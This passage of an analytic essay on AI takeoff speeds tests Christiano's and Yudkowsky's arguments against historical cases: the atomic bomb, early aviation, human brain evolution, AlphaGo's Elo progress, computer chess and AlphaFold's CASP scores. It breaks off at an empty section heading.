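The main criticism of the survey is that AI Impacts went looking for jumps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. It then favoured cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily accessible data, and it left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts itself treats the 32% as a loose upper bound.

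Nuño Sempere tried to survey technologies without this bias and judged that 12 out of 50, or 24%, had made a big jump. His standard was looser than AI Impacts'. If a third of those cases would pass AI Impacts' test, the rate is 8%, which would make large jumps uncommon but not extremely rare.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of technology. The first transatlantic telegraph counts as a jump of 2,085 years because the researchers chose a message of 140 characters. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The Great Eastern's jump of 400 years depends on assuming that ships grew linearly or exponentially. British warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

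A technology can also be important without producing abrupt progress. *observed patterns around major technological advancements* lists penicillin and the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, as major technologies that were not jumps by AI Impacts' definition. In the United States, deaths from syphilis were falling fastest slightly before penicillin came into wide use.

The survey has two further weaknesses as evidence about AI. It leaves out jumps of less than ten years' progress, although an AI model only seven months ahead of trend would be big news. Even the jump made by DeepMind's Go programs, which Christiano estimates at ten years, would barely qualify. The survey also does not test Christiano's main claim, that jumps become rarer as more people work directly on improving something, which Grace lists as an open question. The low rate of jumps in measures close to a product's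 whole purpose, 0.3 per trend, is some evidence for his claim, but it comes from only six trends.

### The atomic bomb

An explosive's strength can be measured as the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons had a figure of about 4,500. On these rounded numbers, explosives had doubled in strength once every 500 years, and the bomb added eleven doublings at once, or more than 5,500 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

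The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, also took enormous effort. It cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. About 90% of the money went on building factories and producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction.

Christiano called the bomb the most extreme model for AI that he found plausible. He thought it no coincidence that the jump happened in a country that was spending more on weapons than almost all the others combined and putting a large share of that money into the bomb. He immediately corrected these figures. The United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the project took only a couple of per cent of the total. The correction weakens his point, because many governments and, by now, several companies could afford a project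 of that size.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano wanted to dismiss the atomic bomb as a precedent too. He said someone could surely draw a graph that made it look like business as usual, especially by plotting destruction against the whole industry's spending rather than per bomb.

AI Impacts has collected the figures for such a graph. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton around 1920, and ammonium nitrate with the same energy cost about $5,600. Building one more early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the whole cost of the project is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. These numbers are rough, because the price of a single bomb comes from an anecdote about an admiral talking to a pilot, and the conventional prices cover only the explosive and not the rest of the weapon. Even so, there is no sign that the first atomic bombs released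 energy more cheaply than conventional explosives. An American plan for nuclear weapons from 2013 works out at about $400 a ton. By cost, the bomb began as an expensive prototype and improved later, much as Christiano would expect.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that such a graph exists, but it doesn't remove the jump. A single aircraft could carry an atomic bomb with the energy of twenty thousand tons of TNT, which would have taken a huge fleet of bombers to deliver. The damage an attacker could do in one flight increased abruptly in 1945, whatever the cost per ton.

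AI Impacts attributes the size of this change to the gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei, rather than to the chain reaction. No amount of money spent on better chemical explosives would have taken the figure from 2 to 4,500. The chain reaction explains why no weak atomic bombs came first. Below a critical mass, too many neutrons escape for the reaction to sustain itself, so half the material doesn't give half the explosion. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the first nuclear reactor, built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. He said that an almost critical reactor preceded it by only an hour.

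Concentrated effort explains why the bomb was built when it was. A project half the size would probably have built much the same bomb some years later, just as a less stubborn businessman than Field would have laid much the same cable. The order of events also mattered. Grace notes that by the time scientists understood a bomb was possible, it seems to have already been worth attempting on a huge scale. This was an overhang, because the money and industry needed were in place before the idea. If physicists had discovered fission in 1890, small teams might have spent decades on reactors and enrichment, and other governments would have had far more warning.

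The time it took to copy the bomb supports this division. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and knew from August 1945 that a bomb would work, but it did not test one until 1949 because the engineering and the production of fissile material were slow.

### The Wright Flyer

The Wright brothers, two bicycle makers from Ohio, made the first controlled, powered flight in a heavier-than-air machine in December 1903. Their better-funded rival Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department, but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac nine days before their flight. Yudkowsky attributes the brothers' success to their focus on stability and use of a wind tunnel. He adds that they built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew just 80% slower than the Flyer did.

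The Flyer is therefore good evidence that a very small team can beat a better-funded one through better ideas and engineering, but much weaker evidence that such a team can change the world by doing so. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the Flyer's top speed of about 30 miles an hour was roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. Christiano said that people had to make the Flyer much better before it was important, and that flight became more like an industry as they did so. He thinks the Flyer's initial unimportance is closely connected to why so few people had been working on flight. There was little money in such a limited machine, so the brothers had few competitors.

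The survey doesn't count the Flyer as a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes cases where a measure goes from zero to something, because every new invention does that. The first aeroplane was also 40 feet wide, with no albatross-sized models before it, and nobody regards this as important. AI Impacts argues that a new technology that starts at a level that matters should also cause a jump in some broader measure people were already trying to improve.

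In aviation, that broader jump came 16 years later. The record airspeed rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress before 1956. Range also grew, and by 1919 it had reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing that year in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record for transatlantic speed jumped in a single day because aircraft had been getting faster for years before they could fly that far. If the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

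By 1919 aviation was no longer neglected. Governments had just fought a war with aeroplanes, and several teams were competing for a large prize from the *Daily Mail*. The jump still happened, so competition and steady improvement do not prevent jumps on a measure with a threshold. But they make such jumps easier to foresee, because outsiders can watch the range and speed of aircraft increase each year.

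### From chimpanzees to humans

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to all these comparisons in the 2021 discussions on the grounds that ships and aeroplanes have nothing to do with minds. He imagined someone in 1800 learning that unknown physics would one day allow bombs that destroy cities. He argued that this person should try to estimate the bombs' power from physics, and that the history of boats and buildings would be almost useless. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that entirely new physics would be a good reason to depart from the usual rate of jumps. But he saw nothing like it in AI, because he had no reason to think that a brain is a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network, so he kept his starting estimate of about 5%. Bensinger answered that no new physics is needed, since general intelligence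 has already taken over the world once.

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Human brains are now about four times as large as chimpanzees', and humans have built cities and spacecraft while chimpanzees have not. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that the difference in ability came mostly from better mental "software", the algorithms the brain runs. He reasons that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough, evolution would have produced human intelligence much sooner.

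Yudkowsky then uses the growth of the brain as evidence about its software. The human brain takes about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows the same thinking on 19%. If further thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses such as the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so he concludes that some improvements in software made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call the equivalent effect the Jevons paradox, as when more efficient lamps lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

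In Ho and colleagues' equation, C = k ln F + b, a better method raises b and helps by the same amount at every scale. In Yudkowsky's account of human evolution, better software raised the equivalent of k, the return on each increase in size. An AI method that raised k would immediately make existing computers more valuable and give the method's owner a reason to buy many more.

However, the inference is weaker than it looks. If B(N) is the reproductive benefit of a brain of size N and c is the reproductive disadvantage of each additional unit of size, selection favours the size at which B′(N) = c. Brains grow if B′ rises, but also if c falls, for example because a species finds richer food. And B′ can rise without a change in software if thinking becomes more useful, as it might in larger social groups. Yudkowsky separates the effect of size on thinking from the effect of thinking on reproduction,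 and he accepts that the fourfold growth gives very little quantitative information about either.

In the debate with Christiano, he also cited elephants, whose brains are about three times as heavy as ours, and the largest dinosaurs, whose bodies could have carried even heavier brains. Neither developed technology. Christiano answered that brain size was the main reason humans did.

Neuroscience gives Christiano some support, because a brain's weight is a poor guide to how many neurons it has. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. They found 257 billion in an African elephant's brain, but nearly all of those were in the cerebellum, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. Large primate brains have more densely packed neurons than most mammal brains of similar size, and humans have about as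 many neurons as expected for a primate brain as large as ours. Parrots and crows pack neurons more densely still, and some have as many forebrain neurons as monkeys with much larger brains. The elephant is therefore a bad example of a huge brain limited by its software. But neuron counts don't fully explain intelligence either, since one study estimated that a pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex.

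If brain size explains most of the human advantage, that is not obviously reassuring, because a fourfold increase is small by the standards of AI. Ho and colleagues' central figures imply that quadrupling training compute improves a model about as much as five months of recent progress. Brain size and training compute are different quantities, but the comparison suggests that either modest scaling can sometimes have dramatic effects or something besides size contributed. AI Impacts responds to the worry about scaling by arguing that developers would already be using enormous amounts of hardware if more of it brought outsized gains. A jump would then require developers to suddenly become able to use more hardware.

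Culture is the most likely addition. AI Impacts points out that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing what they learn. Small improvements in copying can have large effects. If each learner picks up a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of learners will preserve it for ten people on average, compared with twenty at 95% and a hundred at 99%. An AI system can already pass on an exact copy of what it has learned, so better copying may produce little further abrupt progress.

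Christiano's other answer doesn't depend on brain size. In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, he argues that natural selection was not mainly favouring chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at these things, but nothing had pushed evolution to find those changes. When the pressures changed, progress could be very fast. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department and then opens one. Its sales leap, but only because of a strange omission that a profit-seeking company would not have made. Christiano expects AI developers to avoid such omissions because they want useful systems from the start.

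*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that evolution moves in small steps. If small steps produced such a large change in ability, there must be places in the space of possible minds where a small change greatly increases ability, and people who search directly for intelligence may be more likely to find them. The essay also doubts that developers search for it directly, since they train and test AI on narrower substitutes. A reply under the essay defends Christiano on the grounds that selection for general intelligence may have begun only recently. Progress since then could have been continuous but fast, in which case human evolution is little evidence either way.

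The objection about substitutes seems more damaging, because Christiano's argument depends on developers continuing to look in the right places, and they have failed to do so before. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks. For years afterwards, most AI researchers neglected neural networks, which now dominate the field. Far more people are now looking for improvements, with far more money, so another omission on that scale is less likely, but most of them are working on variations of the same few designs.

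## Go programs from 2012 to AlphaGo Zero

Neural networks became popular again in the 2010s, and one of their early successes was at Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built a program that beat the European champion in October 2015. Two years later it had a program far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky and Christiano both regard this as a jump, but they disagree about how large it was and what it implies for AI in general.

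### How the programs worked

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Chess programs look several moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody had found a formula that scored Go positions well. From 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programmers used a new kind of tree search that didn't need one. The program plays thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, counts who wins, and tries moves that have done well more often in later games. The best programs also used simple patterns from expert games to decide which moves to consider, and reached a strong amateur level.

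*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which kept the tree search and added two neural networks. One of them, the policy network, gives every possible move a probability. DeepMind trained it on nearly 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best result from any other group. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.

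The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game are almost identical and share a result, so the network memorised the games. Training worked once the team used 30 million new positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself.

At each step, AlphaGo's search follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the move's average result, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that a strong human might play, and the bonus for a move shrinks as the search tries it more often. The search scores a new position as V = (1 − λ)v + λz, where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one quick simulated game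 (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and λ is 0.5. If the network's estimate is 0.6 but the quick game ends in a loss, the position scores −0.2.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that outputs both move probabilities p and an estimate v of the winner. The search starts from p and arrives at better probabilities π, and the finished game supplies the true winner z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

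l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second pulls p towards π, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from in the next round. AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0. This training loop resembles the one in Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, although the program improved only its play, not its method of learning.

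The table gives ratings from the two papers. A player rated d Elo points above an opponent should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a player 230 points ahead should win 79% of games. CPUs are general-purpose processors, GPUs are graphics chips that also run neural networks quickly, and TPUs are Google's AI chips. AlphaGo Master has the same design as AlphaGo Zero but began by learning from human games.

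| Program | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 2015 version | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo on one machine, 2015 | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo on many machines, as it played Fan Hui, 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo as it played Lee Sedol, 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

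### Christiano's estimate

Strength in Go can be measured in stones, because a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. One amateur rank is worth about one stone. Before AlphaGo, Grace found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that programs had improved by about one stone a year. Progress was uneven. In the best record of the 1990s, a series of challenge matches against strong teenagers, the handicap that programs needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and then stayed there for another three. Between 2009 and 2013 a program called Zen gained nearly one rank a year on an online server.

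In the 2021 debate, Christiano first made his estimate in stones. The best programs of 2012 ranked at four to five amateur dan. He read DeepMind's graph as showing that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four to five stones stronger, and that extra hardware during play explained one of those stones. That is close to the old trend. DeepMind's best system then gained about eight more stones, which left it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed about three of these to compute and counted the rest as six years of progress, or five after allowing for inflated ratings. He called this system "AlphaZero", but the graph he cited shows AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero is a later program that plays chess as well as Go.

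Christiano repeated the calculation in rating points. The best system was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in the five years from 2012 to 2017, so it arrived 11 years early. He subtracted at least two years for hardware used during play and something more for inflated ratings, which left seven to nine years. In a later note he gave ten years as his overall best guess. This is best read as a judgement, because he didn't show the arithmetic and it is above the range he had calculated.

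The starting date also looks wrong. The 3,200 figure almost certainly comes from the 3,256-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone, but Silver and colleagues list that version of Crazy Stone as being from 2015. Counting from 2015, sixteen years of progress took two years, a jump of 14 years before any deductions. Part of that jump made up for unusually slow progress in Go programs just before AlphaGo.

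Inflated ratings have the opposite effect, making the jump look too large. Silver and colleagues warn that AlphaGo's ratings are unrealistically high when it plays mostly against closely related programs, and they included the matches against Fan and Lee to correct for this. The top of the scale is still hard to check. A gap of 3,256 points means that Crazy Stone should beat AlphaGo Zero about once in 140 million games, so the gap has to be estimated from a chain of matches between programs of intermediate strength, and the errors at each step add to the uncertainty. Because the two mistakes have opposite effects, ten years seems a fair central guess, though seven or fourteen would not be surprising.

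### Stones, rating points and surprised experts

Yudkowsky complained that the use of stones relied on hindsight. He asked what a graph of chess progress would look like measured in pawn handicaps, but dropped the point when Christiano explained that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of rating points.

Measuring progress in stones rather than rating points makes little difference here. At DeepMind's conversion of 230 points to a stone, 3,200 points is 14 stones, or 14 years of progress at the old rate of one stone a year. At 200 points a year, it is 16 years. DeepMind's handicap games suggest that the difference is even smaller. Four handicap stones, which amounted to three free moves under the test's rules, raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, or about 200 a move. The gap between Christiano's five-year and ten-year figures comes mostly from how much he deducted, and for what.

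DeepMind's 2016 paper notes that people had expected a program to need at least another decade to beat a professional. Christiano replied that DeepMind's marketing could always find an expert with a really bad forecast. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), published the day before the Lee match, gives this some support. It traces one such forecast to Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, and finds that others disagreed. Michael Bowling, who had led work on computer poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was off by a year.

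But Coulom's forecast looks better on DeepMind's scale. Brundage puts Lee at roughly 3,500 points. A program that started at 1,929 in 2015 and gained 200 points a year would have reached him in about 2023, not far from the decade Coulom predicted. Christiano first said that beating the best human was not a big discontinuity, but later conceded that he had understated how much of the gap lay below Lee's level. Yudkowsky didn't foresee AlphaGo's rapid progress either, and lost money betting against it.

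### People and hardware

Christiano's explanation is that hardly anyone had been investing in Go, and that even the first AlphaGo took far more engineering than any earlier attempt. The record supports both points. In Grace's list, individuals or pairs wrote most of the leading programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone, and university groups wrote the rest. Brundage puts the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, some with long experience of computer Go. He could find no earlier program that ran on more than about 36 CPUs. Training AlphaGo's main networks took about four weeks in total on 50 GPUs.

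Neither DeepMind paper gives a budget. According to a University of Alberta timeline, Google reportedly paid over $500 million for DeepMind, but that price was for the whole laboratory.

While DeepMind was developing AlphaGo, one or two researchers at Facebook were working on their own Go program, darkforest. It also combined a neural network with tree search, and its largest version used 64 GPUs. In a few months it improved by two or three ranks and reached five dan, slightly below Zen and Crazy Stone. So a very small team could make quick gains with neural networks, but darkforest was still several stones weaker than AlphaGo.

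Tuning accounted for some of that remaining distance. DeepMind found that averaging the policy network's predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 57.0% but made each evaluation nearly eight times slower. Against the match version of AlphaGo, the program won 55% of its games without the averaging and only 5% with it. The team also found that the policy network improved through self-play was the stronger player by itself but made the search worse, presumably because it concentrated on a single best move where humans consider several. Settling either question required building the whole system and running many test games.

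### How far the causes can be separated

DeepMind tested AlphaGo with different main parts removed, using the same machine each time. The complete program had an Elo rating of 2,890, which was 961 points above Crazy Stone's.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating | Share of the lead over Crazy Stone that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 | none |
| Without the value network | 2,416 | 49% |
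| Without the quick simulated games | 2,177 | 74% |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 | 85% |
| Without either network | 1,457 | all of it |

The losses from removing each of the three components on its own add up to 208%, so they can't be shares of the credit. Each component is worth more when the others are present, and even the quick simulated games, which every strong program already had, seem to account for most of the lead. An ablation can show that a component was necessary, but not how much of a jump came from the new component.

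In the last row, AlphaGo without its neural networks was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone, despite having 50% more CPUs. AlphaGo's lead depended on the networks, since extra CPUs and a bigger team had not produced a better program of the old kind.

The networks also needed the right hardware. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was rated 2,181, and Brundage concluded that on comparable hardware it might have been only slightly better than its rivals. The same tests weaken that conclusion, though his caution about the large cluster is sensible. A second GPU raised the rating to 2,738, and going from two to eight added only 152 points. A hobbyist in 2015 could easily have obtained two GPUs, though the machine's 48 CPUs would have been harder to get. The cluster that played Fan Hui used about 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs as the single machine, and was rated 250 points higher, which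 is roughly the one stone that Christiano allowed.

Brundage also made a forecast from these tests by extending the line relating GPUs to rating as far as the thinking time in the Lee match. The line reached about Lee's level, so more hardware alone might have been enough to match him, although DeepMind also improved the networks. Brundage added that a first attempt with the same algorithms and the hardware of 10 or 20 years later might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. On that view, the size of a jump depends partly on how long people wait before trying.

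More hardware during play can't explain the later jump, because AlphaGo Master rated 1,119 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol while using a twelfth as many TPUs. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games and traced much of the improvement to the design. Replacing the old layers with residual ones, which make very deep networks easier to train by passing their input forward alongside their output, added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Learning without human games contributed less than the publicity suggested, since AlphaGo Zero finished only 327 points above Master.

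Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the result as evidence against Hanson, who had doubted that a system's architecture matters very much. Two changes of architecture added 1,200 points, equal to six years of progress at the old rate, which supports Yudkowsky. But residual networks came from image recognition, a much busier field, and anyone could read about them. DeepMind was partly drawing on an overhang of ideas that other people had developed for other purposes.

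AlphaGo Zero also used a great deal of compute in training. It played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. At 150 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, that is more than nine years of searching, so DeepMind must have run over a thousand searches in parallel. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts the program's training compute at 300,000 times that of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Christiano's deduction of two years covers only the hardware used during play, so his ten years still include any gains from this training compute. The papers don't report training the same network with much less self-play, which would show how large those gains were.

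### Computer chess

Chess is close to a control case for Go. Programmers began working on chess in the early 1950s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and better hardware accounted for about half of progress in both chess and Go.

Neural networks had much less effect on the trend in chess than in Go. Giraffe, written in 2015 at Imperial College London by Matthew Lai, who later worked on AlphaGo Zero, was one of the first chess engines to use deep learning. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, gives its rating as 2,412, about the level of an ordinary engine from the late 1990s. In 2017 DeepMind applied to chess, with AlphaZero, much the same method that had put Go programs about ten years ahead. Grace, in *Time for AI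 to cross the human performance range in chess*, estimates from DeepMind's graph that AlphaZero reached a little under 3,500 points. The best program on the main Swedish rating list had 3,529 in 2019 and 3,558 in 2020. The two scales may not match exactly, and the graph is small and poorly labelled, but AlphaZero seems unlikely to have been more than a year or two ahead.

This fits Christiano's view that jumps shrink as a field gets more attention. But there was also more room for neural networks to improve Go programs, because chess programmers already had good formulas for scoring positions and Go programmers had none. Yudkowsky also pointed out that DeepMind had little to gain from raw strength in chess and wanted a simpler, more general program.

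The chess record isn't perfectly smooth either. Grace found steady gains from 1985 to 2007, a leap in 2008 when a new version of the engine Rybka appeared, and almost no progress in the next five years. The engines of 2013 were about 250 points better than those of 2006, which is five years of progress at the old rate, and nearly all of that gain came from the one leap. So a mature field can still advance in sudden jumps. Progress in chess also didn't depend on large teams. Robert Houdart wrote Houdini, the top engine of 2013, by himself, using ideas from open-source programs and advice from people around the world. Chess had a long history of people trying things and sharing the results, which Go lacked and which a count of full-time staff wouldn't include.

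Christiano accepts that if improving AI were like improving Go programs, progress would be extremely fast. He expects slower progress mainly because far more people work on AI than ever worked on Go. But DeepMind had another advantage that would remain even in a larger field, which is that a Go program can play itself millions of times and learn for certain who won each game, so it never runs out of reliable training data. How fast AI could learn to do AI research depends partly on whether researchers can find a test of success that is as easy to run and as hard to dispute.

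## AlphaFold and the prediction of protein structure

DeepMind's next big advance was in biology, where a program can't check its answers by playing against itself. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring a shape can take months or years of laboratory work. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), public databases then held about 180 million protein sequences but only about 170,000 structures. Researchers had been trying to predict shape from sequence for about fifty years. They couldn't check every possible shape, since by one estimate a typical protein has 10³⁰⁰.

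### CASP scores from 2006 to 2020

Since 1994, research groups have tested their methods every two years in a blind contest, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have only just measured, and withhold the measurements. Competitors typically have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The hardest category contains proteins with no detectable relation to any known structure. CASP is unusually good evidence about jumps in performance, because competitors can't train on the answers or choose a test afterwards that favours their method.

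The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. One lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds Pₙ, the percentage of amino acids that lie within n ångströms of their true positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, slightly less than the width of a carbon atom. The score, as *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* defines it, is the average at four distances:

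GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4.

A prediction that places 40% of a protein's amino acids within 1 Å of their correct positions, 65% within 2 Å, 85% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å scores 72, the average of the four percentages. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in 2018, explains in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that random predictions score about 20 and predictions with a roughly correct overall shape score about 50. Scores exceed 90 only when the small details are also right, and at that level a prediction is about as good as a laboratory measurement.

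The 2006 contest took place during a long period in which scores improved little. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* reports that the best median score across all targets rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002, then stagnated. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) found that the winning score on the hardest targets had barely moved in the ten years before 2012. DeepMind entered with AlphaFold 1 in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 in 2020. The table combines AlQuraishi's description of the early years with later scores from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) and averages from CASP's organisers.

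| Contest | Best team's score on the hardest targets | Average of the best models from any team on the hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2012 | nearly flat | – |
| 2014 | slight rise | – |
| 2016 | about 40 | 52.9 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold 1) | under 60 | 65.7 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 | about 85 |

AlQuraishi called AlphaFold 1 roughly "two CASPs in one", or more exactly 1.8, which put it about a year and a half ahead of the recent trend. The size of AlphaFold 2's lead depends heavily on the choice of trend. Extending the rise from 2016 to 2018 gives almost 80 for 2020, which makes its score of 87 only about a year early, but that line already includes AlphaFold 1. A line through the all-target medians from 1994 to 2016 rises by 0.6 points a year, which would make AlphaFold 2's median of 92.4 about fifty years early.

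Forecasts from the time are a better guide than either line. In 2018 AlQuraishi wrote that if the new pace continued, the average score on the hardest targets might reach about 85 in 2022. AlphaFold 2 reached that level two years sooner. He also recalls expecting scores above 90 on most targets only in the late 2020s, which would make AlphaFold 2 about eight years early, although he didn't publish that forecast. Two to eight years ahead of expectations seems a fair range. AlphaFold 2 also did best on 88 of 97 targets, in a contest where the top groups had usually been close together.

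### Co-evolution and AlphaFold 1

Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes. If two amino acids touch and a mutation changes one, a matching change in the other often keeps the protein stable. Researchers therefore line up many related sequences and look for pairs of positions that have changed together, because those positions are probably close in the folded protein.

Academic groups had been developing this approach, co-evolution, for about seven years before AlphaFold 1. According to CASP, the precision of the best predicted contacts rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016, and 26 methods in 2016 beat the best method of 2014. Jinbo Xu's group had begun using deep neural networks to clean up the contact predictions. So progress had sped up before DeepMind competed.

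Xu and DeepMind then independently took the same step, from predicting whether two amino acids touch to predicting how far apart they are. Xu's program kept only the most likely distance for each pair. AlphaFold 1 kept the network's probability pᵢⱼ(d) for every distance d between amino acids i and j, and used these to score a whole shape. In simplified form, the score is

E = −Σ log pᵢⱼ(dᵢⱼ),

which is low when all the distances in the shape are ones the network considers likely. The program then adjusted the chain step by step to reduce E. DeepMind's team had tried more complicated ways of folding the chain, and found halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough.

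AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold 1's improvement came from simple ideas like this one and half from careful engineering of the network. He also thought that academics together had nearly enough to rival it. Xu had the distance predictions, and Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had a much better program for folding the chain, but they were competitors and didn't combine their work. DeepMind also had some academic help. David Jones, who had led one of the first successful co-evolution methods, is a co-author of *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, by Senior, Evans and colleagues.

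### The components of AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 was a new design. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes a network that starts from the protein's sequence, the aligned sequences of its relatives and, where they exist, known structures of similar proteins. Earlier methods reduced the aligned sequences to statistics about pairs of positions before passing them to the network. AlphaFold 2 works on the aligned sequences directly, so it can pick up patterns that involve more than two positions and learn to ignore irrelevant sequences.

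The main part of the network, the Evoformer, has 48 blocks. It keeps one array for the aligned sequences and another for the relation between every pair of amino acids, and each block uses each array to update the other. The pair entries are also updated in triangles, which are sets of three amino acids. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A can't be more than 11 Å from C. The designers made it easy for the three entries in a triangle to influence one another, but didn't force the network to obey this rule.

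A structure module then produces the coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts them all at the same point and moves them into place. This let DeepMind train the whole system on errors in the final shape. AlphaFold 1 had only learned to predict distances, and a separate procedure did the folding. AlphaFold 2 also feeds its output back through the network three more times, a step called recycling.

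DeepMind even found a partial substitute for self-play. It used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins with unknown structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and measured structures. Three quarters of the training examples came from the predictions. A confident prediction can be wrong, unlike the result of a game of Go, but the extra data still improved accuracy considerably.

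### What the ablations found

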